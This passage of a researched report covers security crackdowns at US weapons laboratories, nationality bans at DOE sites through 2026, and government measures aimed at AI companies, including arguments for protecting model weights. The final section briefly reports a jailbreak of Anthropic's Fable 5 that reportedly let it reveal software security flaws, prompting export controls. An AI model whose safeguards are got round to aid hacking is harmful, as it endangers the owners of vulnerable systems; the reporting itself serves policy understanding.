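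A few effects reached people outside the weapons programme. Los Alamos flew home several groups of researchers, some from foreign universities, who had come to use its powerful magnets. GAO counted at least 135 lost magnet-days (the number of magnets multiplied by the days they were unavailable). The laboratory also cancelled a training course for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Some inspectors began work without the training, and officials said the episode had damaged the laboratory's reputation with the agency.

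GAO found that chemistry, energy and environmental research had suffered little, partly because this work seldom had critical deadlines. Lost time is also harder to see without deadlines, because a chemist who published a paper six months late would not have missed an official milestone.

### Retirements and a new contractor

Many employees were furious with Nanos. Dozens of scientists signed an online petition for his removal, most of them anonymously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head of Troubled Los Alamos Lab Resigns*. He announced his resignation in May 2005.

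By that summer, 178 people had retired since the previous October and another 298 retirements were pending, according to the Daily Nexus, a University of California student newspaper. Together they would be a 90% increase over the year before, and would raise the retirement rate to nearly 6% of the workforce, from about 3% in each of the two previous years.

The laboratory's spokesman, James Rickman, blamed uncertainty about who would run Los Alamos and what would happen to pensions. The University of California had managed the laboratory since the 1940s, but in 2003, the year before the shutdown, DOE decided to open the contract to competition, citing management problems that the university had not adequately addressed, according to GAO.

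Rickman's explanation is plausible, but the shutdown may also have been a cause. Retirements hardly changed in the year after DOE announced the competition, then jumped the following year, when staff faced the aftermath of the shutdown and the approaching deadline for bids. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* reported in March 2005 that scientists and managers linked low morale to both.

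In June 2006 Los Alamos National Security, whose owners included the engineering firm Bechtel and the University of California, took over Los Alamos. A similar partnership took over Livermore in 2007. The university had earned about $8.7 million a year from running Los Alamos, but bidders for the new contract could propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million. Seventy percent of the fee depended on performance, so NNSA could impose the kind of financial penalty that the Rudman panel had wanted in 1999.

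The feared mass departure did not happen immediately. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reported that about 95% of employees had responded to job offers from the new managers by May 2006, though not all of them necessarily accepted. *Departing Scientists Eye Future* (Wong, 2008) reported that 430 people left on the same day in January 2008, but they left with severance pay under a plan to save money instead.

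### The case against the laboratory's culture

Nanos blamed the shutdown on his staff, calling them "cowboys and buttheads" who thought they were above the rules. NNSA's site manager also complained of a culture of noncompliance and said Los Alamos was ten years behind other DOE facilities in carrying out safety practices.

The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Plutonium had contaminated two employees, and workers had narrowly escaped death when a crane hit a power line. A report to management in 2001 had found that employees considered the safety and security rules an obstacle to their research.

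Some people continued to break rules after the shutdown began. In March 2005 several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off their protective equipment. In June two others inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them was hospitalised but did not report the incident to managers for seven weeks.

Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, disputed this picture. He and a colleague compared accident records and concluded that Los Alamos had been safer than comparable DOE laboratories since 2000. He told Physics Today that spending a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but two months made no sense. Lee McAtee, who ran the laboratory's safety division, replied to him in a letter, *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). McAtee wrote that Nanos had acted because he had little confidence that the laboratory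 had identified its own risks.

Holian and NNSA could both have been right, because accident rates mostly reflect common injuries, while NNSA was looking for warning signs of rare disasters. A laboratory can have few falls and cuts and still handle plutonium carelessly.

It is also unclear whether the shutdown made Los Alamos safer. Another letter to Physics Today reported that the accident rate was 2.0 for the first half of 2004 but 2.5 for the first nine months, which included the start of the shutdown. The writer blamed the increase on stress and artificial deadlines. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and employees under scrutiny may have reported injuries they would previously have ignored.

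### Gusterson's explanation

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who had described the mood among weapons scientists in 2000, traced the laboratory's decline in *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011). He had studied American weapons scientists since 1987, and those at Los Alamos now told him that morale was the worst in the laboratory's history. He blamed politicians and managers, and divided the decline into three stages: the reaction to the Wen Ho Lee case, Nanos's leadership, and management for profit after 2006.

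He argued that officials had mistaken problems with the laboratory's organisation for defects in its culture. Los Alamos made scientists return disks to a central store, although they worked on several mesas spread over a large area. A disk could easily be in someone's office safe when an inventory was due. Livermore, which kept much of its classified data on a secure network and did not require a central store, had no similar trouble with missing disks.

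This is a good explanation of why Los Alamos kept losing track of disks. The laboratory's remedy partly supports it, since managers moved data onto networks and destroyed most of the disks. But a poor storage system does not explain why employees falsified an inventory or why a student worked with a laser without eye protection.

Gusterson was also too confident that the laboratory had solved its earlier problems. He wrote that removing floppy disk drives had made it impossible for anyone to copy weapons codes as Lee had. But in 2006, despite the 1999 controls and the seven-month shutdown, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

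He criticized the new contract's incentives. According to the publisher's summary, the management fee rose tenfold, and the government no longer considered the number or quality of scientific papers when it evaluated managers. Scientists felt discouraged from raising concerns that might reduce their managers' bonuses, and the number of peer-reviewed papers fell sharply. If that is right, the contract recreated the problem Baker and Hamilton had found in 2000, when fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting mistakes. Other factors, such as the job cuts, could also have contributed to the fall in publications.

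### The reviews of 2012 and 2015

Congress asked the National Research Council to assess research at the three weapons laboratories. The council's first report, described by Lab Manager in 2012, covered how management affected the quality of science and engineering. The reviewers found a "broken relationship" between NNSA and the laboratories that threatened to erode that quality. They traced the problem to intrusive oversight that had grown out of past safety and security failures at Los Alamos. The loss of trust was greatest there but had spread to Livermore and Sandia.

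Staff and managers believed NNSA was micromanaging them. In one case, NNSA headquarters had tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement about how to do a technical task. The reviewers said that distrust had made the laboratories averse to risk and might be discouraging experiments, which need more approvals and can go wrong in more ways than computer simulations.

They disagreed with Gusterson about the contractors. The change of contractors had been stressful and had added about $100 million a year to overheads at both Los Alamos and Livermore, but they did not consider it the root cause. Their finding that the distrust had also reached Sandia supports this, because Sandia had kept the same contractor since 1993. The extra overhead still left the laboratories with less money for research.

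The reviewers also thought that safety and security had improved so much that they no longer needed special attention. They recommended that NNSA reduce its reporting demands and let laboratory leaders set the scientific direction. Ten years earlier, Hamre's commission had similarly asked DOE headquarters to judge results and leave the methods to the laboratories. The changes DOE began to implement in 2002 had not achieved this.

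In 2015 the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories reviewed all of DOE's laboratories. Its report, *Securing America's Future*, called them national assets that had not reached their full potential and recommended ways to make them more efficient and effective. The report widened the concern from the weapons laboratories to the whole system, but it is weaker evidence about the security crackdowns, because a laboratory can fall short of its potential for many reasons.

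### What recovered

Most of the delays from the 2004 shutdown lasted about a year. The laboratories kept enough capable people to maintain the weapons, and in 2012 the National Research Council found their staff strongly committed to the work. Retirements rose in 2005, but the figures do not show whether they returned to normal. The 2008 cuts make later departures hard to compare with earlier ones.

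Foreign participation in DOE's unclassified laboratories may never have fallen much. Hamre reported that foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff there between 1996 and 2000, which included the first year and a half of the crackdown. These figures do not cover the weapons laboratories, where Congress had barred most new visitors from sensitive countries for nearly a year.

Trust took much longer to recover. Reviewers in 2000, 2002 and 2012 all described its breakdown, under three Energy Secretaries from both parties. By the last review, two of the three weapons laboratories had also changed contractors. Officials added oversight after each new failure and kept it after the laboratories had dealt with the failure. By 2012 the security systems had improved, but NNSA was still supervising the laboratories as though the systems had not.

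The security improvements also lasted. After 2004, Los Alamos had far fewer classified disks that could be lost, and much of its secret data had moved to networks that it could monitor. The laboratory had begun this work in 2003, while it was fully open. It cut its stock by about 45,000 items before the shutdown, three times as many as it destroyed during the shutdown.

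## The return of nationality bans at the laboratories, 2018–2026

The moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries ended in October 2000. Congress deleted its text from federal law in 2013 but kept the requirement for background checks on visitors from those countries. In August 2018, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress ordered a two-year trial in which DOE would run its own checks alongside those of the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, then compare their speed and effectiveness. By then officials had begun to worry that scientists on American payrolls were also taking money from the Chinese government.

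### Talent programmes and DOE's order

A talent-recruitment programme offers researchers money and other benefits for bringing their knowledge to the country that pays them. A Senate subcommittee reported in November 2019 that China had openly recruited US-based scientists this way, and that American grant-making agencies had done little about it.

In 2018, earlier than most agencies, DOE began restricting collaboration between the researchers it funded and colleagues from sensitive countries. It has barred its employees and laboratory contractors from foreign talent recruitment programmes since 2019, according to *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025), a statement to Congress by the head of DOE's intelligence office. A 2020 order also restricted other activities sponsored by a "country of risk", DOE's term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Laboratory staff had to disclose such activities,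 each laboratory had to report the disclosures quarterly, and only the Secretary of Energy or a delegate could grant an exemption.

Compliance with the order was poor. In *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025), the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General examined all 89 disclosures that 16 laboratories had made in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 and found that 49 lacked required information. Laboratories had failed to submit nine quarterly reports, and the board responsible for reviewing the reports and exemption requests had never done so. The order set no penalty for violations. Another investigation found that one laboratory employee had falsely denied foreign activities from 2019 to 2021.

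DOE accepted the recommendations but objected that the inspectors had looked only at reporting and administration, which was not enough to conclude that national security was at risk. An incomplete form does not mean that a secret was lost, but the order depends on disclosure, so DOE is unlikely to notice a false form if nobody reads them.

### The China Initiative and the scientists who left

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or appointments. In one case from a weapons laboratory, former Los Alamos scientist Turab Lookman pleaded guilty in January 2020 to lying about his involvement with China's Thousand Talents Program. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

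Some of the university cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative, with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

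*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best data on how scientists reacted. It reports a survey of 1,304 tenured and tenure-track faculty of Chinese origin at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages could be too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole.

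The same researchers tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations listed on their papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, with a growing share going to China. These figures avoid the survey's problem because they record what people did. They cannot isolate the initiative's effect, though, because departures were already rising before 2018, China was spending more on research, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel in 2020 and 2021.

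Interviews suggest that the fear affected scientists' daily work. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025) describes a Chinese-born physics professor who will no longer publish with anyone who lists a Chinese affiliation, and another scientist, who is not Chinese, who had stopped answering emails from China. Nearly all of this evidence is about universities, whose staff had not chosen to work at a secured site. It shows that Chinese-origin scientists in the United States felt under suspicion, but not how many left a DOE laboratory or turned down a job at one.

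### The ban of April 2025

In 2024 both chambers of Congress put nationality bans into their drafts of the annual defence bill. The Biden administration objected in June that DOE already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The Senate Intelligence Committee had unanimously approved a wider proposal that would have covered every DOE laboratory and added Cuba to the list of countries. Congress dropped that version, as Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, and enacted the narrower one in December.

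Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter non-public facilities that directly support NNSA's work. The ban covers the three weapons laboratories, the plants that make warhead parts, and sites that support nuclear propulsion for the Navy. To waive it for one person, the Secretary of Energy must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand, according to the U.S. Code, that:

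- admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States;
- the person will see no classified information or Restricted Data;
- DOE or NNSA has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- the background check found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

The ban exempts US citizens, including dual citizens, and permanent residents. It also exempts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and participants in certain nonproliferation and counterterrorism exchanges. DOE may still admit anyone to a facility, or part of one, that NNSA neither funds directly nor uses for its mission. Ambrose reported that laboratories could partition mixed-use buildings, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, to decide which areas the ban covered.

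Unlike the 1999 moratorium, this ban has no end date and applies to people already working at the laboratories. At a House hearing on 12 February 2025, the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, said that about 100 citizens of the four countries worked there and that the number was "coming down" (Zhang, 2025, *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*). Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil, counted about 60 Chinese citizens who were not yet permanent residents. Mason's figure may include some permanent residents, who could stay. Sandia's director did not testify, and spokespeople for all three laboratories declined to tell Physics Today how many people the ban affected.

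Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to outside scientists who use its neutron source, announced that citizens of the four countries would lose access to the laboratory's computers as well as its buildings. They could still be named on an experiment proposal as long as they did not make up the whole team, but their colleagues would have to do the on-site work.

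DOE has published no count of waivers. Tilden told Congress in December 2025 that DOE granted them only as the law allowed, which could mean many or none. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, expected DOE to grant none. "The way the government works, that never happens," he told Physics Today. During the 1999 moratorium, DOE reportedly approved every waiver request.

Congress restated the ban in the defence bill it passed in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill also required DOE to tell Congress about serious counterintelligence failures and to train specialists to protect employees from foreign spies during visits to laboratories abroad. The training addressed a risk that visitor bans do not cover, which is that employees may disclose information while abroad, as Peter Lee did in China.

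### The campaign to cover all 17 laboratories

The ban left 14 DOE laboratories open to Chinese and Russian scientists, and its supporters soon tried to bar those scientists from these too. In March 2025, Republican Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. The bill went to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and the legislative tracker PolicySoup still lists it there (*GATE Act of 2025*, 2025).

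In January 2026 Cotton, Lee and nine colleagues wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright urging him to act. Cotton and Lee wrote again on 23 June. In their press release, carried by EIN Presswire as *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), they said that Democrats on the committee were blocking the bill. Lee chairs that committee and Republicans hold the majority on it, so Democrats could delay the bill but not outvote its supporters on their own.

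Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, led a House version of the GATE Act. The text on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and has no bill number. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported on the bill on 14 August and predicted support from both parties. That prediction fits poorly with the senators' complaint about Democrats. As of August 2026, neither chamber had passed the act.

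| | Ban in force since April 2025 | GATE Act, House text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, plus other NNSA sites | All 17 DOE laboratories |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba |
| What it restricts | Entry to non-public facilities | Access to premises, information or technology |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt |
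| Test for a waiver | National security interest, and three other conditions | Benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver |
| Time to adjust | Nearly four months | None |

The GATE Act would restrict much more than the present ban does, including remote access, but its waivers would be easier to grant. The secretary would have to consult DOE's intelligence chief and a senior FBI counterintelligence official, and could weigh scientific and economic benefits as well as security. The U.S. Senate's *GATE Act* has the same test. A laboratory with several hundred Chinese researchers would struggle with the number of waivers, because each needs a separate written certification and anyone without a waiver would lose access on the day the bill became law.

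The House Intelligence Committee's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would deny intelligence funding to national laboratories that do not restrict access for citizens of designated countries, ExecutiveGov reported. A laboratory could in theory keep its foreign scientists and give up the money.

### How many Chinese nationals work at the laboratories

The figures in this debate count different things.

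| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 Chinese, 1,608 Russian, 304 Iranian | Visits to DOE laboratories, from Senator Joni Ernst's office |
| Fiscal year 2023 | More than 8,000, out of about 40,000 foreign citizens | Chinese and Russian citizens with access to laboratory premises, information or technology |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals |
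| Fiscal year 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment |
| Fiscal year 2025 | More than 5,000 | Times that Chinese nationals used shared research facilities, in person or remotely |

The 2025 figures are DOE's, as cited by Cotton and Lee in their June letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Adding them together could count some people twice, since a scientist on a long assignment may also book time on an X-ray source. The senators do not say how many of the 2,100 employees are permanent residents, whom their bill would not affect. According to The Washington Times, a House report of December 2025 found that nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals worked at the laboratories as researchers and contractors.

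Most of these people work outside the weapons laboratories. Argonne's director told the February 2025 hearing that his laboratory had almost 1,000 foreign nationals, including a few hundred Chinese citizens. Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, had 50. The 1,300 long-term assignments alone are about eight times the roughly 160 people the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore counted before the 2025 ban.

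### The case for a ban

Cotton and Lee rely heavily on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which they say obliges every Chinese citizen to help the country's intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. If so, a background check is of limited use, because it can reveal a scientist's existing ties but not whether Chinese officials will later put pressure on the scientist or on relatives in China.

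This argument applies equally to Chinese citizens with green cards, who have the same duty under the same law, yet both the ban and the GATE Act exempt permanent residents. Lawmakers may reasonably think that people who have settled in the United States are more loyal to it or have less to fear, but vetting is supposed to assess those individual circumstances.

A better argument for a ban is the number of people DOE must otherwise vet and monitor. DOE gave about 40,000 foreign citizens some form of access in 2023. Tilden, who defended the vetting system, conceded that thorough checks and continuous monitoring needed "significantly enhanced" oversight and coordination. The inspector general's findings on the 2020 order give reason to doubt that DOE will notice when someone's circumstances change. A ban requires much less judgement, and its sponsors argue that waivers would still admit the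 people the country most needs.

Supporters also argue that unclassified research can do harm. The House Select Committee on China, in *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), identified about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had DOE support and involved research relationships with Chinese institutions. About 2,200 involved China's defence research and industrial base, including, in some cases, the academy that designs its nuclear weapons. In one example, researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee worked with a Chinese military company on a paper about electronic conductivity.

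The committee had found a real weakness in DOE's oversight, since other US agencies had already restricted some of these partners. But the papers are poor evidence for a ban on people. American scientists can write papers with a Chinese institute without anyone from China entering a laboratory, and anyone can read the results once they are published. The stronger worry is that collaborators learn unpublished techniques and other things while working together, which a count of papers cannot measure.

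### The case against

Mason told the same House hearing that Los Alamos had seen espionage since the Second World War, but that the cases generally involved classified information, which no foreign national may see. The other three directors knew of no confirmed cases at their laboratories in recent history. As in 1999, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there was no spying. But Mason's answer suggests that a ban on foreigners doing open research targets a different group from the one that did the known damage.

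Hecker called the ban "a move in the wrong direction". He argued that a laboratory has to attract the smartest people and then manage the risk, and that places like Los Alamos know how to do that. A displaced Livermore physicist described some of those precautions to Physics Today. The physicist could use only certain computers, and someone else administered the physicist's own machine.

DOE's own intelligence chief, Tilden, also preferred a narrower approach, advising Congress in December 2025 to keep developing "tailored and risk-based strategies" that would avoid blanket prohibitions. He said that both the weapons laboratories and the open ones relied on a global pool of talent. He had reason to defend his department's methods, but his job was to catch spies, so he is unlikely to have taken the threat lightly. DOE already had a tool for this approach, a 2018 matrix that ranks emerging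 technologies by risk and sets controls on foreign involvement accordingly.

Another objection is that exclusion could help China. Kenny Evans, who studies research security at Rice University, said many researchers worry that the United States is "fueling China's abilities" by pushing people out. This is plausible because the migration data show that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving and more of them were choosing China. Nobody has published where people excluded by the laboratories go next, so it is unclear whether the same applies to them.

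Critics also fear that suspicion will spread from foreign nationals to Americans of Chinese descent, as it did after the Wen Ho Lee case. Federal agencies must carry out research security policies without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) called on agencies to assess whether their safeguards against discrimination work.

### Effects so far

No published study measures what the 2025 ban has done to research at the weapons laboratories. The most detailed account is still Physics Today's, from May 2025. About 60 people, mostly Chinese, lost access to Livermore's campus in February, two months before the deadline, and moved to an off-site building. One displaced physicist could still run simulations and analyse data, but some colleagues no longer had the apparatus to continue their experiments. The physicist felt isolated and was looking for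 a solution at Livermore or another job in the United States.

The ban interrupted some experiments, but one account from the first few months is not enough to establish how many, or whether American colleagues took them over. Hecker thought it would be years before anyone understood the harm. A proper assessment would need the number of people who left and where they went, the waivers requested and granted, and the experiments that stopped. The laboratories and DOE hold most of those records.

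DOE has tightened access at both the weapons laboratories and the open ones, so comparing the two will not settle the question either. Berkeley Lab, an open-science laboratory in California, told its staff that from 8 December every visitor from a sensitive country would need DOE's approval before arriving. Approval could take up to 60 days, four times the 15 days that Congress recommends for checks at the weapons laboratories. Berkeley also stopped employees from countries of risk from hosting visitors from sensitive countries, and advised staff to consider postponing some events.

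## Government security measures aimed at AI companies, 2024–2026

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are private, unlike the government-owned weapons laboratories. Until 2026 the US government mostly let OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors decide whom to hire and how to guard their research.

In debates about AI companies, "security" can mean stopping spies and thieves from taking a company's models or research. It can also mean preventing a model from helping its users do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, which this section calls model safety. Most of the government's measures in 2026 concerned model safety, but one of them shut foreign employees out of their own company's newest models.

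### Aschenbrenner's case for state protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for government-imposed security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027. He expected its successors to be decisive in military competition between countries, and wanted to protect two things:

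- **Model weights**, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the work that went into it.
- **Algorithmic secrets**, the technical methods that companies use to build better models. Aschenbrenner estimated that these could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

He did not think China would gain much by stealing the weights of 2024's models, but he thought protecting the weights of later models would take years of preparation. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because companies were already working on the methods that might lead to AGI, and a researcher could reveal them in conversation. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, though only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

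Aschenbrenner thought that companies could defend themselves against ordinary commercial spying, as some trading firms do, but not against a determined effort by the Chinese state. An unnamed security expert had estimated that China could probably still steal a model's weights, if that were its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the companies. Aschenbrenner argued that only the government had the necessary expertise and the power to vet people intensively and threaten them with prison for leaking. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks. Researchers would work in the sealed rooms that officials use for secret material, hold security clearances, be monitored constantly and have much less freedom to leave their jobs.

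He answered the objection that such security would slow research by arguing that a slowdown affects a country differently than a company. A company that accepted a 10% slowdown alone would fall behind its competitors. If every company accepted it, the United States would keep a lead while advancing at 90% of its former speed, instead of losing everything to theft. He assumed, without establishing either point, that strict security would stop nearly all theft and that weak security would allow total theft. He also left out the researchers who would refuse to work under such conditions.

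His argument about timing was stronger. He expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually and argued that imposing extreme measures all at once would slow research far more than building them up gradually.

At least one theft of the kind Aschenbrenner feared has been proven in court. He had cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, almost certainly the same man, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and nobody has shown publicly whether they did.

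### Later versions of the argument

Other writers proposed milder versions of the idea. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the government work with companies to raise security requirements for AI laboratories and data centres. It also urged the country to attract AI talent from around the world, which strict vetting could make harder. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, emphasized government help.

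On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said Chinese intelligence officers would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that the White House had told agencies to help protect advanced AI but had created no dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, although it had created one for quantum computing.

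Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) took a position closer to Aschenbrenner's. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November by Just Security, a website on law and national security, they argued that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They proposed eight measures the president could take.

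### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it the administration's first direct response to the national security implications of advanced AI. The order directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

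Under the order, companies could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The period had come down from 90 days, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order binds federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies, and its text rules out using it to authorize compulsory licensing. It is a model-safety measure because the reviewers examine what a model can do, not how well the company guards it.

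That same week Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which did address theft. It directed the Defense Department, DOE and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. The help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Here too, companies can refuse the help that the agencies must offer.

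Companies might well want the government's help vetting job candidates. In California, where most AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator to look into a candidate must disclose the investigation, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it describes. Under the memorandum, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

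### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on civilian technology. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any other country or to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 days earlier. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it was essentially the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use.

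Unlike the order and the memorandum, the letter was binding. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that it warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on one named company without writing a general rule. HSF Kramer described it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and other computing hardware.

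The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV reported that researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 could reveal security flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

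David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave a different account, saying that officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Axios reported that the administration had earlier asked the company to delay the release. The State of AI relays both claims. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaw was without seeing the government's evidence, which Anthropic said it had received only verbally.

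Whichever account is right, the dispute was about misuse of a model, not theft. Yet the licence requirement was based on nationality. That makes some sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, and Bloomberg reported that the letter cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. But the requirement applied equally to Anthropic's Canadian, British and Chinese employees, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily.

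### How deemed exports work

The letter could apply to people inside Anthropic's offices because of the deemed-export rule, which had also worried scientists at DOE's laboratories. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code as an export to the recipient's country of nationality. If a company needs a licence to send a chip design to China, it also needs one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in California. The regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the company needs no licence if the engineer has a green card.

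Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have followed this rule for decades. They write technology control plans that set out who may see which material and under what conditions. If an employee needs controlled technology, the employer applies for a licence and includes the employee's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

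AI companies had mainly needed to worry that a model might answer a question with export-controlled information. An employee testing an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical weapons, for example, could receive controlled technology that nobody had stored in a file. Most employees never do such work, so a company could limit the risk by restricting a few jobs.

The June letter removed that option for two models because it covered access to the models, regardless of their output. A foreign employee who used Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet would have needed a licence. The letter made no exception for the people who had built the models, so Anthropic had to cut off its foreign staff. Accounts differ on which staff lost access. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which would include permanent residents, while Just Security used the narrower legal term "foreign person".

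Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of everyone who used its models, and HSF Kramer reported that the government had given the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026).

### From restriction to release

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the time the models were offline at 18 days. No public figures show how many employees lost access or what work they had to postpone.

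Anthropic had negotiated and did not go to court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its own loss of access.

The episode made users' nationality more important to AI companies, which had mostly ignored it. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect information on users' citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Commerce lifted the controls only for those two models, and the bureau can still send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

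### The reported plan to bar foreign staff

The government may have come close to adopting a broader restriction before the letter. The technology news site The Information reported that officials had floated barring foreign employees at US companies from using frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Just Security relays this report without naming an official or citing a draft, so it is weak evidence of how seriously anyone considered the plan. The report is plausible, because ten days after the order the government imposed much the same restriction on one company.

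The Information also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully against limits on foreign talent. According to The State of AI's summary, his reason was that keeping a lead in AI requires recruiting top talent regardless of nationality. OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing this, because foreign nationals are a large part of the technical staff at the leading companies. The government has announced no general ban on foreign talent.

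### A voluntary review with secret rules

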